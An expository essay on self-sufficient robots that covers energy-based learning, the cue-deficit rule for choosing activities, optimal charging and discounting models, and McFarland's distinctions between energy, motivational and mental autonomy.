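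A later experiment, reported in Birk's *Robot Learning and Self-Sufficiency* (1998), certainly used a physical robot. Birk starts from the idea that a robot's energy level indicates how well it is doing. His first criterion compares energy over whole cycles of work and recovery, which gives the robot some feedback about its efficiency. If the robot gets through one cycle with more energy to spare than the last, it has probably been doing something right.

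Birk argues that this feedback is not enough for learning the most basic behaviours or for dealing with emergencies. A cycle includes many movements, and the result at the end doesn't show which of them wasted energy. A robot that cannot yet avoid walls may also never complete a cycle, and then it would learn nothing. He therefore added a second criterion, based on short-term changes in energy consumption, which gives fast, strong feedback that he compares to pain. Energy consumption is a reasonable sign of trouble because an electric motor draws more current when something blocks it, as when a robot pushes against a wall.

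The two criteria make up for each other's weaknesses. A robot judged only by its short-term consumption could do very well by never moving, but it would fail over a whole cycle because it would never recharge.

Using both criteria, Birk's robot learned which simple sensor processes to couple with which elementary motor functions. These couplings let it avoid obstacles by touch and by infrared, and recharge by steering towards the light. Steels's team had written behaviour systems for all of these by hand in 1994, so Birk's result shows that a real robot could learn a good part of that program from its own energy record. Birk still had to provide the sensor processes and motor functions.

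Energy is a particularly good learning signal in this arena because fighting the lamps is work "paid in energy", as Constructor University describes it. A robot that neglects the lamps ends up with less charge in its battery. Most jobs don't reward a robot with energy. The office robot that collects soda cans could keep its battery charged by staying beside its charger all day and never picking up a can, so someone would have to give it a second measure of success, for collecting cans. Fujii, Holthaus and colleagues faced a similar problem with the Miro-E, a social robot that had to manage its battery and also engage its user. To balance the two, they used Q-learning, in which a machine learns from rewards how good each action is in each situation.

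### Cooperation in larger groups

Birk also studied how robots could come to cooperate when they shared an energy supply. An extended version of the ecosystem contained a "head", a camera on a mount that could turn and tilt. The head could see well but could not move around, so it could not reach the charging station and depended on cooperation for energy. The mobile robots, called moles, could reach both the charger and the lamps.

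Constructor University's *The Basic Ecosystem* says that the arena can be modelled as an N-player prisoner's dilemma. In such a dilemma, each member of a group does better by not working, whatever the others do, although all would do better if everyone worked than if no one did. As an invented example, suppose four robots share a charger. A robot uses 4 units of energy to dim a lamp, which releases 12 units for the four to share equally. The robot gets back only 3 of those units, so it loses 1 by working. But if all four dim a lamp, each receives 12 units and uses 4, a gain of 8. If one stays idle while the other three work, it receives 9 units and uses none, so it gains 1 more than if it had worked.

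Steels's robots could not all stay idle for long, because a shortage raised the work parameter of any robot that experienced one, even when a self-interested robot would have left the lamps to the others. This rule kept the total work near what the pair needed, but chance determined how they divided it. The dilemma is harder for robots that can learn to stop working when working doesn't benefit them, and Birk's later papers deal with ways to sustain cooperation among such agents.

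He and Julie Wiernik published work in 2000 on strategies that depend on an agent's partners, in a version of the dilemma where each agent can vary how much it cooperates. This version suits the arena better than a choice between cooperating and refusing, because a robot can knock against a lamp a few times and then leave. Other papers cover the evolution of trust, and one from 2003 examines cooperation in groups of up to 25 agents.

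These papers are weaker evidence about physical robots than the 1998 experiment is. The title of the 2000 paper calls the dilemma a "real-world instance", but this could mean only that the problem came from a real arena. The experiments with twenty-five agents were probably simulations, because that many robots would have crowded an arena that began with two robots and one charger.

### What the robot contributed and what the designer contributed

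With learning, two robots that started with identical programs could be doing very different amounts of work some cycles later. Nobody had decided that one should work less than the other, and Steels says the result surprised him. To predict what one robot would do next, an engineer now needed to know both robots' histories, so the robots had become more autonomous in Pfeifer and Scheier's sense.

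The designers still chose how the robots would respond to their experience. Their rule made a robot with spare energy work less. If an owner had wanted the lamps kept as dark as possible, a programmer could have reversed the rule, and the robot would have learned from the same energy record to work harder. Birk's robot had more to learn, but Birk also decided that efficient cycles counted as good and sudden energy use as bad.

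A designer can also leave some of these judgements to the learning process. In the simulations of *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024), agents keep updating the rewards they learn from. Agents whose rewards lead them to behave badly tend to die, so survival implicitly tests the rewards. The designers don't have to specify which behaviour to reward, but they still build the agents' world and the process that changes the rewards.

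Survival is only one possible measure of success. Wawerla and Vaughan contrast Birk's robots with a working robot whose owner wants as much valuable labour from it as possible and doesn't care how long it lasts. If the work is urgent enough, as in a rescue, the owner may do best to have the robot spend its last energy on the job instead of driving back to the charger, whereas Birk's robots would have had to learn to keep enough energy to get back.

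## How should a robot divide its time between work and refuelling?

A robot that learns by trial and error when to recharge may not survive its first serious error. In *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots*, Wawerla (2010) therefore considers such learning unsuitable within a single robot's lifetime. The alternative is to give the robot a good rule from the start, and McFarland had been working on such rules for animals since the 1970s.

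Animals have more needs to balance than a robot that only works and recharges. Tyrrell's *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection* (1993) gives the example of a zebra that could graze, walk to a water hole or stand still because a predator is near.

### The basic cycle

In work with Houston from 1981, McFarland described an animal by a set of internal variables, such as hunger, thirst and body temperature. Each variable is one axis of a graph, and the animal's condition is a point that moves as the animal eats, drinks or rests. Some values are fatal, and these limits form a boundary that Wawerla calls the lethal hull. The animal dies if the point crosses it. Wawerla also separates essential resources, such as oxygen or food, which have lethal limits, from dispensable ones, such as mates or nesting material, which an animal benefits from but can live without.

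McFarland and Spier (1997), in *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*, applied this idea to a robot that earns money for its owner. In the simplest case, which Wawerla describes, the graph has two axes, energy and money. The robot's basic cycle has three stages: 

- while it works, it earns money and uses energy;
- while it looks for fuel, it uses energy and its money stays the same;
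- while it refuels, it gains energy and may have to pay for it.

The three stages trace a loop on the graph, and the shape of the loop depends on whether the energy is free. The loop can safely stay open if the robot earns more than it pays for energy, so that it starts each cycle with the same charge and a little more money. But a loop that drifts towards a lethal limit is not sustainable, even if no single cycle looks dangerous.

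Suppose a robot has 100 units of energy. Each cycle it uses 40 units at work and 15 on the way to the charger, then recharges by 50. It reaches the charger with 45 units the first time, 40 the second and 35 the third. On the tenth cycle it has nothing left, although it had recharged nine times. A rule that only checked whether the robot reached the charger each time would have missed the problem until the end.

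Wawerla finds the three-stage cycle unbalanced because it includes the trip from work to fuel but not the trip back. His version has four stages, with separate values for the travel time and energy use in each direction. He includes both trips because travelling between activities uses energy and takes time that the robot could have spent working or charging.

### Debts that cannot be recovered

The farther a robot is from its charger, the earlier an energy deficit becomes irrecoverable. Wawerla and Vaughan simulated a small office robot with a battery of 2.8 ampere-hours. It drew 2 amperes while driving and took about 85 seconds to get from its work site to the charger. The trip therefore used about 1.7 per cent of a full battery, which was the robot's point of no return at the work site. Doubling the distance to the charger would raise that point to 3.4 per cent but would not change the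 lethal limit, an empty battery.

In the two-resource problem, an animal or robot needs two things, such as food and water, but can pursue only one at a time. Spier and McFarland studied this problem in *Possibly optimal decision-making under self-sufficiency and autonomy* (1997).

In *Hedonic quality or reward?*, Lewis and Cañamero (2016) set the same problem for a Nao, a small humanoid robot. It had two artificial needs, energy and hydration, which it met by walking up to red or green plastic balls and reaching for them. Each "bite" reduced the matching deficit by 10 points. Otherwise both deficits rose by 0.4 points a second, and the robot died if either reached 100. A robot that started with both deficits at 20 had 3 minutes and 20 seconds to find and consume both resources.

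Suppose the food were two minutes' walk in one direction and the water two minutes' walk in the other. The robot could reach either one at the start, but after eating it would need four minutes to walk to the water, and it would run out of water on the way. Two deficits of 20 would be enough to create an irrecoverable debt in that arena, but they would hardly matter if the food and water were side by side.

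### The cue-deficit rule

Under McFarland and Spier's rule for choosing between two activities, the robot multiplies its deficit in each resource by the cue for that resource, meaning how strongly it perceives the resource or how available the resource seems. It then pursues the resource with the larger product.

Suppose an animal's food deficit is 0.6 and its water deficit is 0.4, on a scale where 0 is a full supply and 1 is the lethal limit. There is little food about, so the food cue is 0.3, but a stream is close by and the water cue is 0.8. The products are:

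- food: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18;
- water: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

The animal drinks, although it is hungrier than it is thirsty. If the other numbers stay the same, it keeps drinking until its water deficit falls to 0.225, where the two products are equal, and then looks for food.

This is the opportunism in the title of McFarland and Spier's paper. The animal takes advantage of what its surroundings offer, even when that isn't what it needs most. This makes sense because the water is easy to get now and may not be later, when the animal has wandered off after food. In the Brussels robots of 1994, energy debt and energy drain similarly multiplied the attraction to coloured lights. But those robots added the products together at the motors, while the cue-deficit rule selects one activity.

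The rule comes from an older one that Sibly and McFarland derived in 1976. They assumed that a larger deficit does more harm, and measured the harm as the square of the deficit. Reducing a deficit of 6 by one unit therefore lowers the harm from 36 to 25, a gain of 11, while reducing a deficit of 2 by one unit lowers it from 4 to 1, a gain of 3. For small amounts, the gain is proportional to the deficit times the amount obtained. How much the animal obtains in a given time depends on how available the resource is and how quickly the animal can consume it. The best choice is therefore the resource with the largest product of deficit, availability and consumption rate.

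The third quantity, accessibility, can depend on equipment. In Wawerla's example, soup is more accessible with a spoon than with chopsticks. In 1996, Spier and McFarland tested the three-part rule on a simulated animal that could use tools. This animal did better than both one that never used a tool and one that always did. A year later, McFarland and Spier merged availability and accessibility into the single cue.

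The derivation shows that the rule picks the activity that reduces total harm fastest at that moment. This is the best choice over a whole day only if nothing the animal does now affects its options later. Wawerla also notes that Sibly and McFarland used squares purely for mathematical convenience. Squaring makes large deficits count for more, but it gives the lethal limit no special weight. If the food deficit in the example rose to 0.95, the product for food would be 0.285, and the animal would still drink first. Drinking lowers the product for water, so the animal would soon turn to food, but if the food was far away it might not reach it in time. A measure of harm that rose much more steeply near the lethal limit would prevent this, but it would make the rule more complicated.

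McFarland and Spier programmed the rule into real robots of the kind Steels had described and found a more basic problem. A robot that cannot see a charging station has an energy cue of zero. Because the rule multiplies by this cue, the result is also zero, and the robot would never look for a charger, however empty its battery became.

Spier solved this with an "ambient cue", a small fixed amount that represents the robot's confidence that there is a charger somewhere. Suppose a robot at work has a work deficit of 0.2 and a work cue of 0.5, giving a product of 0.1. With an ambient energy cue of 0.15, it leaves to look for a charger when its energy deficit passes about 0.67. With an ambient cue of 0.1, it wouldn't leave until its battery was completely empty. The robot's survival therefore depends on the size of the ambient cue, which the designer has to choose.

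It would be better for the robot to set such a number from experience. *Adaptive motivation in a biomimetic action selection mechanism* describes a model, based on the basal ganglia (structures deep in the brain), that adjusts its motivations to how densely resources are scattered. The model let a robot behave more economically when possible, without reducing its chances of survival. Spier and McFarland put a simulated animal in a Skinner box, a chamber where an animal operates devices to get rewards, and let it learn how available and how accessible each of two resources was. Wawerla accepts that the animal learned accessibility but says they did not show that it learned availability.

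Lewis and Cañamero avoid the zero in another way. Their rule adds the deficit to the product:

motivation = deficit + (deficit × α × cue)

α sets how much weight the robot gives to what it perceives. When it sees nothing, the second part is zero, but the deficit alone still drives it to search. This small change can reverse a choice. If α is 1, the motivation to eat in the earlier example is 0.6 + 0.18 = 0.78 and the motivation to drink is 0.4 + 0.32 = 0.72, so the animal now eats. It drinks first only if α is above about 1.43. The multiplication in McFarland and Spier's rule therefore makes a robot very opportunistic, and an engineer who wants less opportunism can lower α.

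### How close does the rule come to the best possible behaviour?

Spier and McFarland's 1997 paper on the two-resource problem compared the cue-deficit rule with four others in a simulation. They varied how far the robot could see and how the resources were distributed. The four rivals were:

- **Nearest:** consume whichever resource is closest.
- **Neediest:** consume the resource with the largest deficit, and search for it if it is out of sight.
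- **Cheapest:** work out what both deficits would be after travelling to a resource and consuming it, add their squares, and choose the resource with the lowest total.
- **Cheapest in view:** do the same, but if the chosen resource is out of sight, consume the closest one instead.

The cue-deficit rule did very well in all the environments. Spier concluded that only the last of the four alternatives beat it, in an environment with twenty scattered resources and a robot that couldn't see far. Wawerla, who went through the published graphs, rated the rule slightly less highly. He thought the "cheapest in view" rule generally did about as well, and that even going to the nearest resource worked remarkably well for such a simple strategy. The "neediest" and "cheapest" rules did poorly.

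The failure of the "cheapest" rule is the most informative result, because this rule should have benefited from calculating one step ahead and including the energy lost on the way. The "cheapest in view" rule used the same calculation and did well. The two rules differed only in what the robot did when the resource it wanted was out of sight, so opportunism seems to have mattered more in these simulations than careful accounting. This would also explain why the "nearest" rule, which is purely opportunistic, did well.

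The tests do not show how close the cue-deficit rule comes to the optimum. The paper's title includes the words "possibly optimal", and Wawerla mentions no comparison with a calculated best strategy. A rule could rank near the top of the five tested and still fall far short of that strategy. The tests support the more modest claim that a robot with poor vision and no map can do about as well with one multiplication per resource as with a more elaborate calculation.

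The two-resource problem also leaves out options that serve two needs at once. Tyrrell pictures an animal with a rich food source, of value 0.8, to the west, and a poorer food source and a water source, each of value 0.6, to the east. If the animal's food and water deficits are both 0.5, multiplying deficit by value gives 0.4 for the western food and 0.3 for each eastern source. A rule that compares single products sends the animal west, and it then has to come back for water. Adding the products in each direction gives 0.6 for the east and 0.4 for the west, so a rule that compares these totals would send the animal east.

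### The cost of switching

Wawerla and Vaughan object that the cue-deficit rule is purely reactive, responding only to present deficits and cues. Because it cannot look ahead, it fails to account for what the robot loses by switching from one activity to another.

An animal or robot that ignores the energy needed to switch activities risks dithering, which means it keeps changing its mind and gets little done. Suppose a robot standing beside its food has a food deficit of 0.50 and a water deficit of 0.48. If it always attended to the larger deficit, it would take one mouthful, which might lower its food deficit to 0.45, and then cross the arena for water. After a few sips it would have to come all the way back, so it would use most of its energy walking.

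The cue-deficit rule is less vulnerable to this than the criticism suggests, because cues usually get weaker with distance. If the food beside the robot has a cue of 0.8 and the distant water a cue of 0.3, the robot keeps eating until its food deficit has fallen to 0.18. Once it sets off for the water, the water cue grows and the food cue shrinks, so it is unlikely to turn back. The rule therefore takes the effort of travel into account without calculating it.

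But this only works when a stronger cue means an easier trip. A charger's lamp may shine brightly over a low wall that takes ten minutes to drive round, while a charger in the next room may be out of sight. In such cases the robot needs another way to persist with a goal. Bryson argues in *The Impact of Durative State on Action Selection* that hormones provide this persistence in animals. Chemical states last longer than the electrical signals that control the details of movement, and she thinks higher animals have kept hormonal control because it helps prevent dithering between high-level goals.

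Lewis and Cañamero gave their Nao a similar mechanism. Whenever eating or drinking began to reduce a deficit, the program released a simulated hormone that raised α, and half of the extra hormone disappeared every 3.3 seconds. The robot therefore responded more strongly to what it saw for a few seconds after each bite. The food it had just bitten would usually be the largest thing in view, so the stronger response should have favoured another bite.

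The lack of look-ahead is harder to repair. Suppose a robot at its work site has a work deficit of 0.5 and a work cue of 1, and the charger is out of sight. With an ambient cue of 0.6, the robot heads home when its energy deficit reaches 0.83, with 17 per cent of the battery left. In Wawerla and Vaughan's office it would need only 1.7 per cent for the trip, so it stops work much too early. With an ambient cue of 0.5, it never leaves and runs out of energy at the work site. An ambient cue of about 0.51 would make it leave at about the right time, but to calculate that number the designer would need to know the length of the trip and the energy it takes, and would have to recalculate it if someone moved the charger.

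### How long should a robot charge?

Wawerla and Vaughan therefore begin with the trip and ask how much energy a robot should store before it starts work, and how much it should have left when it stops. The usual answers in robotics are to charge the battery fully every time and to return when the charge drops below a fixed threshold. In a 2007 paper, they had found that an adaptive threshold did better than a fixed one in a surveying task, and that a method that maximised the robot's rate of energy intake did much better than either. But this method treated work as equally valuable whenever the robot did it.

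In most jobs, work is worth more the sooner it is done. Economists represent this by discounting, which means multiplying the value of a reward by a number slightly below 1 for every unit of time before it arrives. Wawerla and Vaughan call this number β. If β is 0.9997 per second, a second of work is worth half as much if the robot does it about 38 minutes later. If β is 0.99, its value halves in 69 seconds.

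Wawerla gives three reasons for discounting a robot's work in this way. First, the owner needs to recoup the money spent on the robot, and money now is worth more than money later. Second, without discounting, a robot that could work forever would earn an infinite total under almost any rule, so the totals would not show which rule was better. Third, every robot eventually breaks down, so its program should not postpone most of the work to a time when the robot will probably no longer exist.

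The model has one charger and one work site. The robot starts at the charger with an empty battery, charges for *c* seconds, travels for *d* seconds, works for *w* seconds and travels back for *d* seconds. How long it can work depends on how long it charged:

*w* = *k*₁*c* − 2*k*₂*d*

Here *k*₁ is the charging current divided by the working current, and *k*₂ is the driving current divided by the working current. Wawerla and Vaughan's robot charged at 2 amperes, drove at 2 and worked at 4, so both ratios were one half. If it charges for 1,000 seconds and the trip takes 85 seconds each way, it has enough energy for 500 − 85 = 415 seconds of work. The first 170 seconds of charging only supply the energy for the two trips, so the robot must charge for longer than that to do any work.

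Suppose first that the robot has to do the job only once. The discounted reward from its single work period is

*R*₀ = βᶜ⁺ᵈ × (1 − βʷ) / (−ln β)

The first factor is what a second of work is worth by the time the robot starts, after *c* + *d* seconds of charging and travelling. The rest adds up the value of the work period, second by second, as it goes on declining. A longer charge makes the work period longer but also makes it start later. The best charging time is

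*c* = [ln(1 + *k*₁) / (−ln β) + 2*k*₂*d*] / *k*₁

At the best charging time, the value of a second of work has fallen to 1/(1 + *k*₁) of its starting value when the robot stops working, or two thirds in this case. Any further work would be worth too little to justify the longer charge, which would delay all the earlier work. With β at 0.9997, this drop takes about 1,351 seconds, and the robot needs 2,873 seconds of charging to work for that long and make both trips.

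If the robot is to go on working and recharging indefinitely, a long charge delays every later work period as well as the first. One complete cycle lasts *T* = *c* + 2*d* + *w* seconds, and each cycle is worth βᵀ times as much as the one before. Added up, all the cycles are worth

*R*∞ = *R*₀ / (1 − βᵀ)

Wawerla and Vaughan found no formula for the charging time that maximizes this, but a computer can try every possibility. Their robot's fuel gauge was so coarse that fewer than 3,000 calculations would cover every level it could distinguish. With β at 0.9997, the best charging time is 1,219 seconds, less than half the time a single job takes.

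For a single job, the robot should leave the charger when its battery is about 57 per cent full. For repeated work, it should leave at about 24 per cent. Both answers contradict the common practice of filling the battery, which takes 84 minutes for an empty 2.8 ampere-hour battery charged at 2 amperes.

Wawerla and Vaughan tested the model by running the robot in a simulated office. For repeated work, in trials of 50,000 seconds (nearly 14 hours), the best charging time was 1,170 seconds, about 4 per cent below the prediction. For the single job, it was 2,880 seconds, almost exactly as predicted. They attribute the differences to small variations in travel time, which meant the robot had to keep a little spare energy.

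This is good evidence that the mathematics is right, but weaker evidence that it would work on a real robot. The simulated robot docked successfully every time, its battery charged at a constant rate, and its program had the distance to the charger. Steels's team could not calculate any of these things beforehand, so the Brussels robots adjusted their work parameter by experience. Wawerla and Vaughan point out that real batteries charge at varying rates and suggest adding this to the model. The main advantage of the cue-deficit rule over theirs is still that it needs much less information.

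### Recharging or dying at work

Wawerla and Vaughan's second question is when the robot should stop working. It should either work until it has just enough energy left to reach the charger, or work until its battery is empty and never return. If it left earlier than necessary, it would postpone work that it could have done at once, and discounting makes postponed work worth less. If it left too late to reach the charger, it would run out of energy on the way and waste what it had spent on driving.

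Dying at work brings a bonus, because the robot can use the energy for the trip home to do more work. In the example, the 85-second trip would use as much energy as *x* = 42.5 seconds of work. The value of this extra work is

*R*₊ = βᶜ⁺ᵈ⁺ʷ × (1 − βˣ) / (−ln β)

The robot should go back to the charger if *R*∞ is greater than *R*₀ + *R*₊, which means that all the cycles it could still complete are worth more than 42.5 seconds of additional work now.

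The table compares the two for a robot that charges for 1,000 seconds and works for 415. The values are multiples of *R*₀, the reward from the first work period.

| Discount factor per second | Work loses half its value in | All future cycles | Extra work with the return energy | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9997 | 38 minutes | 1.64 | 0.10 | Recharge |
| 0.99 | 69 seconds | 0.0000001 | 0.0055 | Die at work |

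With the higher discount factor, the robot would give up more than one and a half work periods to gain a tenth of one. With the lower factor, the next work period would begin almost half an hour after the first began. By then, its work would be practically worthless, worth less than even 42.5 seconds of late work.

The bonus in the second row looks too small to justify running out of energy, partly because a 1,000-second charge is too long for such urgent work. If the robot can choose its charging time, it does best to charge for about 166 seconds, which isn't enough for a return trip, and then work until it stops. This earns about 2.3 times as much as the best it could do by recharging indefinitely. In Wawerla and Vaughan's model, with the charging time optimized for each discount factor, the best policy switches from one to the other at a discount factor of 0.9979, where work loses half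 its value in about five and a half minutes. Their simulations agreed closely with this.

A long or expensive trip to refuel can have the same effect as urgency. Wawerla and Vaughan mention NASA's Viking lander, which carried its energy supply to Mars because returning to Earth for fresh batteries was impractical.

The robot has to make this comparison only once. With this kind of discounting, the future looks the same at the end of every work period, so if recharging is the better choice after the first, it is the better choice after all the others. This would not necessarily be true of an animal. Experiments suggest that people and animals discount hyperbolically, which means steeply over short delays and much less over long ones. Wawerla gives the example of someone who prefers one apple tomorrow to two apples in 30 days, but also prefers two apples in 130 days to one apple in 101 days,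 although the wait for the second apple is 29 days in both cases. A robot that discounted like this could plan to return to the charger but, when the time came, keep working until it ran out of energy.

Wawerla and Vaughan call the owner's indifference to the robot's lifespan a key difference between the purposes of robots and animals. In their model, survival is only a means to an end, as it was for Toda's fungus eater. Whether this makes the robot's behaviour any less purposive is a separate question.

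Wawerla and Vaughan differ less from McFarland than it may seem. The robot in McFarland and Spier's basic cycle also earns money for an owner and stays alive to keep earning. But McFarland and Spier treat lethal limits as fixed boundaries that a good rule keeps the robot within, whereas Wawerla and Vaughan let the robot cross them if the reward is high enough.

The model compares only amounts of work and ignores the price of a new robot, which owners usually care about. In the urgent case above, with the best charging times, a robot that works until it dies earns its owner more than twice as much as one that recharges, but the difference is worth less than two seconds of work at the rate that applied when the robot began to charge. Almost any owner would rather have the robot back, unless each second of work was extremely valuable, as it might be in a rescue. Including the replacement cost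 would move the switching point and make the robot return more often. Its survival would still be a means to an end, because its value to the owner would be the reason it returns.

Wawerla and Vaughan suggest that an owner can also fine-tune the robot's behaviour by adjusting only the discount factor, β. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.9997 would turn a robot that works until its battery runs out into one that always returns to its charger, with the same battery, office and program.

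## What did McFarland mean by motivational autonomy?

In *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* (2008), a book about what it would take for an animal or a machine to have a mind, McFarland distinguishes energy, motivational and mental autonomy. A robot can be free of its owner in one respect but not in another. Even if nobody tells the robot when to recharge, an owner who can change its working habits by adjusting one number has a lot of control over it.

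One of the book's main examples is a robot night watchman that identifies intruders, calls for help when necessary and budgets its activities so that it has enough energy for the next night. McFarland adds abilities to this robot one at a time, working towards a robot that people could hold accountable and to which things would matter.

### Three kinds of autonomy

The watchman has energy autonomy if it can get its own energy from its surroundings. It needs a source of energy within reach, a way to find it, and something that makes it set off in time. A timer that sent it to the charger at six every morning would be enough, as long as no night's work ever emptied the battery, but the robot would then leave to charge at six even if there were a burglar in front of it.

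Motivational autonomy concerns which activity the robot takes up. Valenzo, Ciria and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics*, separate selecting a task from planning the movements that carry it out. Hunger affects the selection by making foraging more attractive to an animal and play less attractive. A robot watchman that chose its own route but patrolled only when somebody pressed a button would not be selecting its own task. If it had motivation, a low battery would strengthen its tendency to charge, and a noise at the gate its tendency to investigate.

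To have mental autonomy, the watchman would need a mind of its own. It might, for example, have beliefs about the intruder or dislike being switched off.

According to Lowe, Montebelli and colleagues (2010), in *Grounding motivation in energy autonomy*, energy and motivation are separate enough that most research had dealt with only one of them. They combined the two in a simulated robot that ran on a microbial fuel cell, which uses microbes to produce electricity. The robot's controller evolved in simulation, and states resembling motivations emerged in it. When Lowe and colleagues then changed the robot's energy constraints, it became worse at anticipating, even when the new constraints were much looser. In this simulation, at least, the robot's motivation was closely adapted to its particular energy supply.

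### Automata and autonomous agents

Suppose a designer gives the watchman these four rules:

| Battery | Sound | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent or more | None | Patrols |
| 25 per cent or more | Noise | Investigates |
| Below 25 per cent | None | Charges |
| Below 25 per cent | Noise | Calls for help, then charges |

No operator chooses what the watchman robot does, and its behaviour changes with its battery level and what it hears. McFarland would still call it an automaton, because an automaton, whether animal or robot, follows a particular rule whenever it is in a particular state. Its behaviour can vary a great deal because its state varies. That state can include more than its battery level. McFarland expects a bricklaying robot to monitor variables related to its task, and the watchman could similarly track how long ago it checked each door.

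McFarland accepts that an automaton has motivation, which he defines as the part of its total state that determines its behaviour. But he thinks an autonomous agent has some control over itself, and that its motivational state therefore includes an evaluation of the probable outcomes of its possible actions. To compare these outcomes, the agent needs a criterion of what is better or worse.

This definition is more demanding than some roboticists' use of the term. Lewis and Cañamero describe their Nao robot as motivationally autonomous, although it chose whether to look for food or drink using a formula that combined its deficits with what it saw. No operator made the choice, but the formula did not predict the consequences of either option. A lecture slide from OFAI, the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence, also leaves out evaluation. It describes an autonomous agent as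 self-controlling and motivated, and motivation as a reversible internal process that changes behaviour. Hunger is reversible because it goes away after a meal, whereas losing a leg also changes an animal's behaviour but is permanent. The watchman's low battery would count as motivation by this definition, even if the robot only followed the table.

Motivational autonomy therefore has two senses. In the looser sense, a robot has it if the robot's internal state and perceptions, rather than an operator, determine which activity it takes up. In McFarland's stricter sense, the robot must also evaluate the consequences of its options.

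Suppose the watchman's battery is at 20 per cent when it hears a noise at the far gate. The table makes it call for help and go to the charger. A watchman that could evaluate consequences might work out that checking the gate and then driving to the charger would use 12 per cent, leaving 8, so it could go and look. If the trip would use 22 per cent, it would call for help instead. It would need to estimate how each action would change its own state and its surroundings, but it could ignore irrelevant changes, such as the marks its wheels leave on the floor.

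McFarland did not expect a robot to work everything out in this way, because there are too many variables. He saw the design of autonomous robots as a compromise between rules and cognition. The watchman, for example, could follow a rule to back away from walls, and plan only when it had to choose between the gate and the charger.

The contrast between a robot that follows rules and one that evaluates its options is less sharp than it first appears. A designer could calculate the best action for every combination of battery level and distance, and store the answers in an enormous table. A robot that followed this table would do exactly what the evaluating robot did. The evaluating robot also follows a rule, since it always takes the action that scores best, and it would make the same choice whenever it was in the same state.

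The difference shows when something changes that the designer had not allowed for. If the owner fitted heavier wheels that used twice as much energy, every answer in the table could be wrong, while the evaluating robot would only need a new estimate of how much energy driving uses. The designer decided how that robot should compare its options, but not which one it should take in each case. Self-control of this kind is therefore a matter of degree, and McFarland attributes only a degree of it to autonomous agents.

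### Why outsiders find such a robot hard to control

Pfeifer and Scheier argued that one agent can control another only as far as it knows the other's internal state and how that state changes. For example, a burglar who had seen the watchman robot's four rules could make noises at distant doors until its battery dropped below 25 per cent, keep quiet while it went to charge, and then climb in at the other end of the building.

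But the burglar would also need to know when the battery had reached 25 per cent. That depends on how far the robot has driven and how many noises it has already investigated, neither of which he can see from the street. The roboticist Arkin similarly describes motivational states as reflecting an agent's course through its environment over time as well as what it perceives now. If the watchman had also learned from last week's false alarms to ignore repeated noises, the burglar would need to know about those alarms. If it evaluated consequences, he would also need to know its estimates and its criterion.

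Being hard to control cannot be what makes an agent autonomous, because an automaton can be just as hard to control. McFarland gives an example in an extract published by Oxford University Press, where he imagines working with a robot sheepdog that accepts only two orders, to go faster or slower. Its overriding priority is to keep the flock together, so it adjusts its speed to the slowest sheep. One day a sheep is lame, and the shepherd wants to leave it behind. He orders the robot to speed up, but it speeds up only slightly and then slows down again.

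McFarland calls this robot an automaton that "can do no other", yet the shepherd can't make it do what he wants. Knowing its rule would help him more than repeating the order. For example, if he carried the lame sheep away, the robot would speed up without being told.

The paper *Autonomy* argues that an agent can depend on another for a particular goal and still be autonomous. The watchman may need a human guard to arrest the burglar, but answering its call doesn't give the guard control over it.

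### Does the agent feel what it maximises?

An animal often has to compromise between needs, for example when it is hungry and the only food is out in the cold. McFarland contrasts two accounts of how it does this. In the hedonic view, feelings of pleasure and displeasure from different parts of the body combine, and the animal acts to maximize pleasure and minimize displeasure. In the automaton view, its behaviour and physiology adjust automatically, and the whole system is tuned to produce the best compromise.

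McFarland thinks the fundamental difference between the hedonic and automaton views is that the quantity the animal maximises is explicit in the first and implicit in the second. The total harm that the cue-deficit rule is meant to reduce is implicit, for example, because it appears in Sibly and McFarland's derivation but not in the robot's program.

A system can also represent a quantity explicitly without feeling it. Under the "cheapest" rule, Spier and McFarland's simulated robot calculated the total harm for each option, but it would be odd to conclude that it felt displeasure when the number was high. The hedonic view therefore claims both that the animal represents the quantity explicitly and that the animal feels it. Programmers can easily build a robot that does the first.

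Lewis and Cañamero use the name "pleasure" for a simulated hormone that made their Nao robot respond more strongly to food and drink. In one experiment, they modelled purely hedonic pleasure by releasing extra hormone whenever the robot ate or drank, regardless of how much it needed to. They report that pleasure unrelated to need could also help the robot stay viable and make its behaviour more flexible. But the hormone worked by changing how much weight the program gave to what the robot saw. The program did not compare actions by how much hormone they would release, so by McFarland's definitions the robot fits the automaton view better, despite the variable's name.

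Humans seem to be the easiest case for the hedonic view, because they can say what they feel. In experiments by the physiologist Michel Cabanac, people received money for enduring discomfort, or paid for sandwiches they found more or less tasty. He assumed that such trade-offs involved a conscious mental component. McFarland is not convinced, because an unconscious process can apparently take the place of a conscious motive.

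The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubts that the two views are as distinct as they appear, and McFarland's caution about Cabanac supports him. If people can weigh money against discomfort without being aware of it, then their making a sensible trade-off does not show which view is right. Both views may even be true of the same person, since a feeling of cold could be one of the ways an automatic system gets someone to put on a coat. A person who feels cold would still differ from a thermostat that doesn't, but that difference would not be in how well they regulate temperature.

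### Acting as if it believed something

Beliefs raise a similar problem. Suppose the watchman drives to the charger near the back door whenever its battery is low. A functionalist, as McFarland uses the word, can say that it believes the charger is there, because its design and behaviour fit that description. A realist would want to identify the belief itself, apart from its role in the system.

For McFarland, a realist's belief is an explicit representation. This requires a physical item that carries the information and something, or more likely someone, that uses it. A location stored on a map inside the watchman might be such an item. A robot that simply steers towards a blue lamp has no such item but can still reach the charger every time. McFarland also allows for systems that work towards a goal they do not represent, as Man Without Qualities' *Guilty Robots* (2009) notes.

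A robot that is motivationally autonomous in the looser sense therefore need not have any beliefs that a realist would recognise. A robot that is autonomous in the stricter sense comes closer to having such beliefs, because evaluating consequences seems to require representing them explicitly. McFarland proposes to call a process cognitive only if it manipulates explicit representations. But he also writes in the extract that computer scientists have no problem giving a robot these representations and find the other aspects of mentality difficult.

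McFarland's requirement for subjective experience is higher still, since the agent must receive the experience and know that it does. Somebody who rolls off a sore arm while asleep does not clearly meet this requirement, although we would expect pain to produce exactly that movement. He thinks such behaviour leaves open whether animals or robots have subjective experience.

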